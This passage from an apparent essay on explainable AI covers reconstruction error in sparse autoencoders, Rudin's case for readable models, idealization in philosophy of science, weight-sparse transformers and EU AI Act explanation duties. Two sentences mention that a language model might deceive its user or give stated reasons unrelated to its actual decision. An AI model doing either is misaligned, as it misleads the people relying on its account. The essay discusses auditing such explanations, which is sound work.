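Ameisen and colleagues found that a replacement's agreement with the original model rose with its number of features, and Zhuo and colleagues found that reconstruction improves predictably with more features or more active features per word. But each addition makes the description longer, and neither result shows that the error would eventually reach zero.

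What simplified explanations leave out depends partly on what their reconstruction error consists of. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divided this error into three parts for autoencoders trained on one layer of Google's Gemma 9B. The first part comes from features that the autoencoder hasn't learned, which a larger one might find. A weighted sum of the layer's original activity can predict the second part, the linear error, but not the third, the nonlinear error.

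The nonlinear error seems to contain fewer undiscovered features. New autoencoders trained on it did worse than those trained on the linear error, so adding more features of the same kind may not remove it. It also harms the model's predictions, raising the loss in proportion to the error's size. Using information from autoencoders at earlier points in the model reduced the error, which suggests that part of it comes from describing each layer separately. Cross-layer transcoders partly avoid this limitation, but their errors in Qwen's middle layers are still large.

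A perfect replacement score is easy to get by giving up simplicity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from a model's own neurons and notes that the complete set of neurons scores 1.0 because nothing is left out. When only 10 to 100 units could be active, one family of transcoders scored higher than the neurons, but another did not. The paper's title calls many transcoder features "neurons in disguise", so some may be no easier to understand than the neurons they replaced.

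## Is an approximate explanation good enough, or should the model itself be simple?

A bank that can't fully explain its network can either keep it and give people explanations that are sometimes wrong, or replace it with a model simple enough to read. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for replacement in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Philosophers of science have answered that false models can still give understanding, as they do in physics.

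### An explanation that could replace the model

Rudin argues that if a surrogate agrees with the model on every input, the bank can use the surrogate to make the decisions and no longer needs the model. If the two sometimes disagree, the surrogate misdescribes the model in those cases. A surrogate with 90% fidelity does this in one case in ten, and Rudin concludes that people can then trust neither the explanation nor the model.

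The first half of the argument applies well to the bank, because anyone who found the exact 100-bit tree could use it instead of the network. The second half is too strong, because the bank can run both the three-question rule and the network on each applicant and check whether they agree.

The rule can still mislead an applicant when its verdict matches the network's. Suppose a young renter who has just moved has only one favourable answer, and both the rule and the network reject the application. The rule implies that a second favourable answer would bring approval, but the network would still reject it.

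A surrogate can also match a model's outputs by using different inputs. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, including race as an input, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so the race term may only have made up for effects of age and criminal history that a linear model couldn't fit. Rudin calls both kinds of failure a lack of "faithfulness", though the first is a failure of fidelity.

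COMPAS also needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of answers, and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. A judge can see at once that the short model doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

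A program called CORELS found the three rules by minimising this total:

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The search is hard in general, but CORELS finished it on the Broward County data in under a minute.

### When simplicity costs accuracy

A simple model often loses little accuracy when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as ages, incomes and test results. In 2018, FICO asked competition entrants to build an opaque model of credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's group instead entered a readable model that added up separate effects, which performed as well as the opaque models and won a prize. In an earlier project on New York's electricity grid, Rudin found that algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while readable results helped the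 team correct the data and improve the predictions much more.

These are Rudin's own projects, so they may not be typical. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which the best opaque method was more accurate than the main readable one by less than five percentage points on average. That can still matter, since a rise in the error rate from 10% to 15% means 50% more mistakes.

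Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain why the results vary. They don't define interpretability. They treat it as a restriction that allows some models and forbids the rest, whoever decides which models are readable. A trained model's error then has two parts:

error = lowest error any allowed model could reach + extra error from learning on limited data

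Forbidding models can never reduce the first part. It can reduce the second, because a smaller choice of models leaves less room to fit accidents in the data. These invented figures show both effects:

| Training data | Any model allowed | Only readable models allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 5% + 6% = 11% | 7% + 1% = 8% |
| Many examples | 5% + 0.5% = 5.5% | 7% + 0.1% = 7.1% |

So a hospital with a few hundred patients may lose no accuracy by insisting on a readable model, while a company with millions of examples may lose some. An exception arises when the unrestricted class contains an almost perfect model. The limit on its extra error can then shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the flexibility of the class and m is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples and constants left out, the limit would be 1% for an unrestricted class with C = 100 at the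 faster rate, but 5% for a readable class with C = 25 and no near-perfect model.

Requiring a readable model can also make training much slower. The three-question rule approves people with income and record, or income and a small loan, or record and a small loan. Finding a formula with three such alternatives is computationally hard in general, even when one fits the data perfectly, unless a widely held conjecture about randomised algorithms is false. A longer formula is easy to find. The computer lists every condition of the form "at least one of these three answers holds", which for ten yes-or-no questions makes 20³ = 8,000 conditions, and removes any that an approved applicant violates. Together, the remaining conditions predict well, but there may be too many for a person to read.

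This account requires someone to decide, without looking at the training data, which models are readable. Dziugaite and colleagues leave open what happens when people decide after seeing it, as they often do.

### Many models, equally good

Rudin has a general reason to expect that some accurate models are also readable. The Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy is close to the best. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), accuracy and interpretability conflict only if this set contains no readable model. Rudin argues that the set is often large, because many models fit limited data about equally well, and that a large and varied set probably includes a simple model.

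A large set of accurate models may not include a simple one. Suppose a table has 1,024 rows, and a coin toss determines the right decision for each row. More than 10²³ models get at least 99% of the rows right, but almost certainly none of them has a description much shorter than 941 bits.

The argument is stronger when nobody can predict individual outcomes well. If half of the young renters who have just moved repay their loans, approving them all is right as often as refusing them all. The three-question rule would then predict repayment exactly as well as the network, even though the two disagree on 64 rows. A bank in this position can use the rule to make its lending decisions, so it doesn't need the rule to explain the network. But it has to test the rule against actual repayments, because a fidelity score only measures how closely the rule matches the network.

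Photographs are harder, because a single pixel means almost nothing. Rudin's example is a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as a sparrow's head, and adding up the weighted similarities. It was about as accurate as the opaque network it was based on. A user can see which stored parts contributed to the identification, but not why two parts count as similar, because ordinary network layers still compute the similarity.

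No model that a person can read handles general language nearly as well as a large network does. If Suzuki and Wang are right about how complex good answers are, no short model ever will. Rudin's advice therefore suits a lender or a parole board much better than the maker of a chatbot.

### False models that still explain

Physics students learn to calculate how fast a block slides down a frictionless slope, although no such slope exists. This is an idealization, a deliberate falsehood that makes a model simpler. With friction, the acceleration is:

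g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, θ is the angle of the slope and μ is the coefficient of friction. On a 30° slope with μ = 0.01, the block accelerates only 1.7% more slowly than the frictionless model predicts. With μ = 0.6, a block at rest doesn't move.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls useful idealizations "felicitous falsehoods". She thinks they give understanding by drawing attention to features that matter, as long as their inaccuracies are negligible for the purpose at hand.

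*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) applies this view to surrogates. Critics object that a surrogate works differently from the network, so its account is an after-the-fact rationalization. Fleisher answers that idealized models in science also work differently from the things they represent and still give real understanding. On this view, an explanation doesn't need perfect fidelity or a calculation like the network's. For example, the three-question rule treats age, renting and moving as if they made no difference, which is true for a 50-year-old homeowner.

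Some philosophers reply that only the true parts of an idealized model give understanding, while the false parts are merely convenient. That convenience still matters a lot to someone who can't follow the full calculation. But if these philosophers are right, the reader has to know which parts are true.

In 2019, Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter compared simplified explanations to scientific models that are reliable only within a limited domain, and argued that users need to know where that domain ends. The formula "income + record − 1", for example, works well for applicants who resemble one approved homeowner but is wrong for a quarter of the whole table. A bank that gave out the formula without stating this limit would mislead most of its readers.

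Part of the disagreement is about what to call approximations. Rudin doesn't object to publishing them, but would call them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". With that label on ProPublica's linear model, a judge would be less likely to treat it as an account of how COMPAS works, but still wouldn't know whether it was safe to act on.

### Who can tell that an omission is harmless?

A physicist can calculate the error in a frictionless model by comparing it with a formula that includes friction. A neural network has no such formula that people can read, but anyone who can run the network can test what an explanation of it leaves out.

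For a narrow question, the test can take little computation. A refused applicant may want to know which changes to income, payment record and loan size would bring approval. These three yes-or-no answers have eight combinations, so running the network eight times gives an exact answer. The results would match the three-question rule for a 50-year-old homeowner, but a young renter who has just moved would be refused in all eight runs, so the rule would be useless in that case.

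An auditor looking for age discrimination, however, needs to find the exception that the rule omits. An idealization can therefore be harmless for one person's question and badly misleading for another's, even though its fidelity score is the same.

For larger models, an auditor has to test a sample of cases. If an explanation matches the model on 300 randomly chosen cases, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the two differ on fewer than 1% of cases of the same kind. This doesn't hold for new kinds of input, where simplified networks often stop matching the originals. And nobody knows how to sample from all the situations in which a language model might deceive its user.

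The borrower has only the explanation, so can't do any of these tests. The bank can, but it has an interest in explanations that sound reasonable. Idealization is a good defence of an explanation when somebody with access to the model, and preferably no stake in the result, has checked that the omitted details don't matter to the question at hand. Without such a check, the comparison with physics doesn't justify trusting the explanation.

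Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reaches a similar position. Sullivan rejects Rudin's inference that people should stop using simplified explanations because they "must be wrong", on the grounds that science has never required its models to be strictly true. But Sullivan also argues that researchers must examine each distortion to determine whether it is a successful idealization or a deception. The leading methods for scoring the importance of inputs do not meet that standard, and neither do counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would reverse a decision. Sullivan thus defends simplified explanations in principle but concedes much of Rudin's complaint about the tools people use.

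### Networks built to be readable

A developer could avoid the choice between an opaque network and a short rule by training a network whose parts people can read. Tree regularization was an early attempt, but it shapes only a network's outputs. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers tried to simplify the calculation itself in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code as follows:

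1. Start with a network in which every weight can be active.
2. After each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero.
3. Keep fewer weights as training continues, until only about one in 1,000 is left in the sparsest models.

Each unit then has only a few connections, so the network is less able to spread one concept over many units. The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

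One circuit closes quoted text with the right mark, single or double. An early layer has one unit that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal, which determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 parts and 9 connections.

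Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, then checks whether the average is high enough. The researchers expected this method to fail on long lists, because two signals of strength 1 average 0.2 over ten words or symbols but only 0.02 over 100. The model did fail this way, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list also caused errors in the model.

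These predictions are good evidence because they concern inputs the researchers hadn't used to find the circuit. But the researchers examined only three tasks this closely, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who didn't already know the task would struggle to find the circuit.

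Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. If costs rose in proportion, a model like IBM's Granite 3 8B, which cost $10 million, would cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of active weights has smaller circuits and predicts better, but the researchers haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of active weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the leading ones.

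They also tried using a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together with "bridges" that translate internal activity from one to the other at each layer. When they switched the sparse model's signal from a double to a single quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to write a single mark. A second experiment, on colons at the ends of lines, had a weaker effect. A bridged model is an explanation of another model, so it needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation.

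Research continued in both directions in 2026. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found that far more individual weights had a readable use in sparse models than in ordinary ones, including Pythia-70m, which they used as a control. *Circuit Condensation* instead retrained existing models, with mixed results. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) addresses the effort required to find circuits. For now, researchers can use readable networks to study how small models work, but no lender or hospital could use one in place of a leading language model.

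### An impossibility theorem for regulators

Rao argues that the conflict between complexity and explanation limits what any law can achieve. According to Rao's Regulatory Impossibility Result, no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. The proof runs as follows:

1. If capabilities are unrestricted, a model's Kolmogorov complexity K(f) can exceed any limit k on what people can understand.
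2. Every explanation within the limit then differs from the model on at least one input.
3. The worst-case error is therefore at least the smallest distance between a correct output and a wrong one.
4. As the gap between K(f) and k grows, this minimum becomes too large to neglect.

The last step is wrong. The minimum in step 3 doesn't depend on K(f) or k, so a wider gap doesn't raise it.

Low average error doesn't justify the step either. In the earlier example of the loan form with 20 boxes that nobody ticks, the average error is zero even though the gap is about a billion bits.

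Rao also conflates capability with complexity. A huge table of coin tosses is extremely complex but can do nothing useful, while a short program that repeats AlphaZero's training produces superhuman play.

A weaker version of the theorem is true. A regulator that allows every possible model must allow huge tables whose entries are set by coin tosses, and a short explanation of such a table predicts the entries little better than guessing would. So no law can guarantee a short, accurate explanation for every model that could be built. Whether a particular lender's network has one must be measured.

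Rao sees three possible solutions: restricting how complex models can be, tolerating some error, or no longer requiring that people understand the explanation. Rao also proposes setting a separate standard for each purpose, which is more useful and doesn't depend on the faulty proof. Each standard would state which inputs matter, how much error is tolerable and what kind of explanation is acceptable. Nobody can test an idealization without the same details.

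### What European law requires

Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contradict itself by requiring both transparency and accuracy. The article covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. They must also supply instructions that describe each system's accuracy and limits and, where applicable, help to explain its output.

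Article 86 gives anyone significantly harmed by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many of the Act's duties but didn't change the wording of either article. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which consolidates the amendments, confirms this for Article 13. Under the amended *Article 113*, Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission may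 also limit Article 13 for some products where other laws protect people equally well.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. The amendment left it under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, so it appears to apply already. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and a bank could argue that the right has no effect before then. Systems already on the market by that date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by August 2030.

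Neither article requires an explanation to reproduce the model, cover every input or have zero error. The bank could tell a refused applicant, "We refused you because you are under 25, rent and have just moved." Those three facts guarantee a refusal whatever the other answers are, so this explanation is both short and exact. Whether the law allows the bank to refuse people for that reason is a separate matter.

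European data protection law supports the same conclusion. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the check had used personal data, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A good approximate explanation could therefore meet the legal requirement even where a perfect copy of the model would not.

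These laws require too little of explanations. The AI Act requires providers to report the accuracy of their systems, but Articles 13 and 86 do not require a fidelity score or any other test of an explanation. A bank could blame a refused applicant's payment record, and the applicant would have no way to check whether that was the reason. The bank might not know the real reason either if it had bought the system and could see only the provider's instructions. If the system were a language model, even an honest bank could pass on reasons the model had written that had little to do with the decision.

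Rudin proposed going further and banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The AI Act contains no such ban, and one would be hard to enforce because a company that failed to find a readable model could always say none existed. Rudin's milder alternative is to make companies that sell opaque models report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. In credit and criminal justice, where researchers have already built equally accurate readable models, this would cost companies little and would show customers how much accuracy, if any, they gain from a model they can't read.
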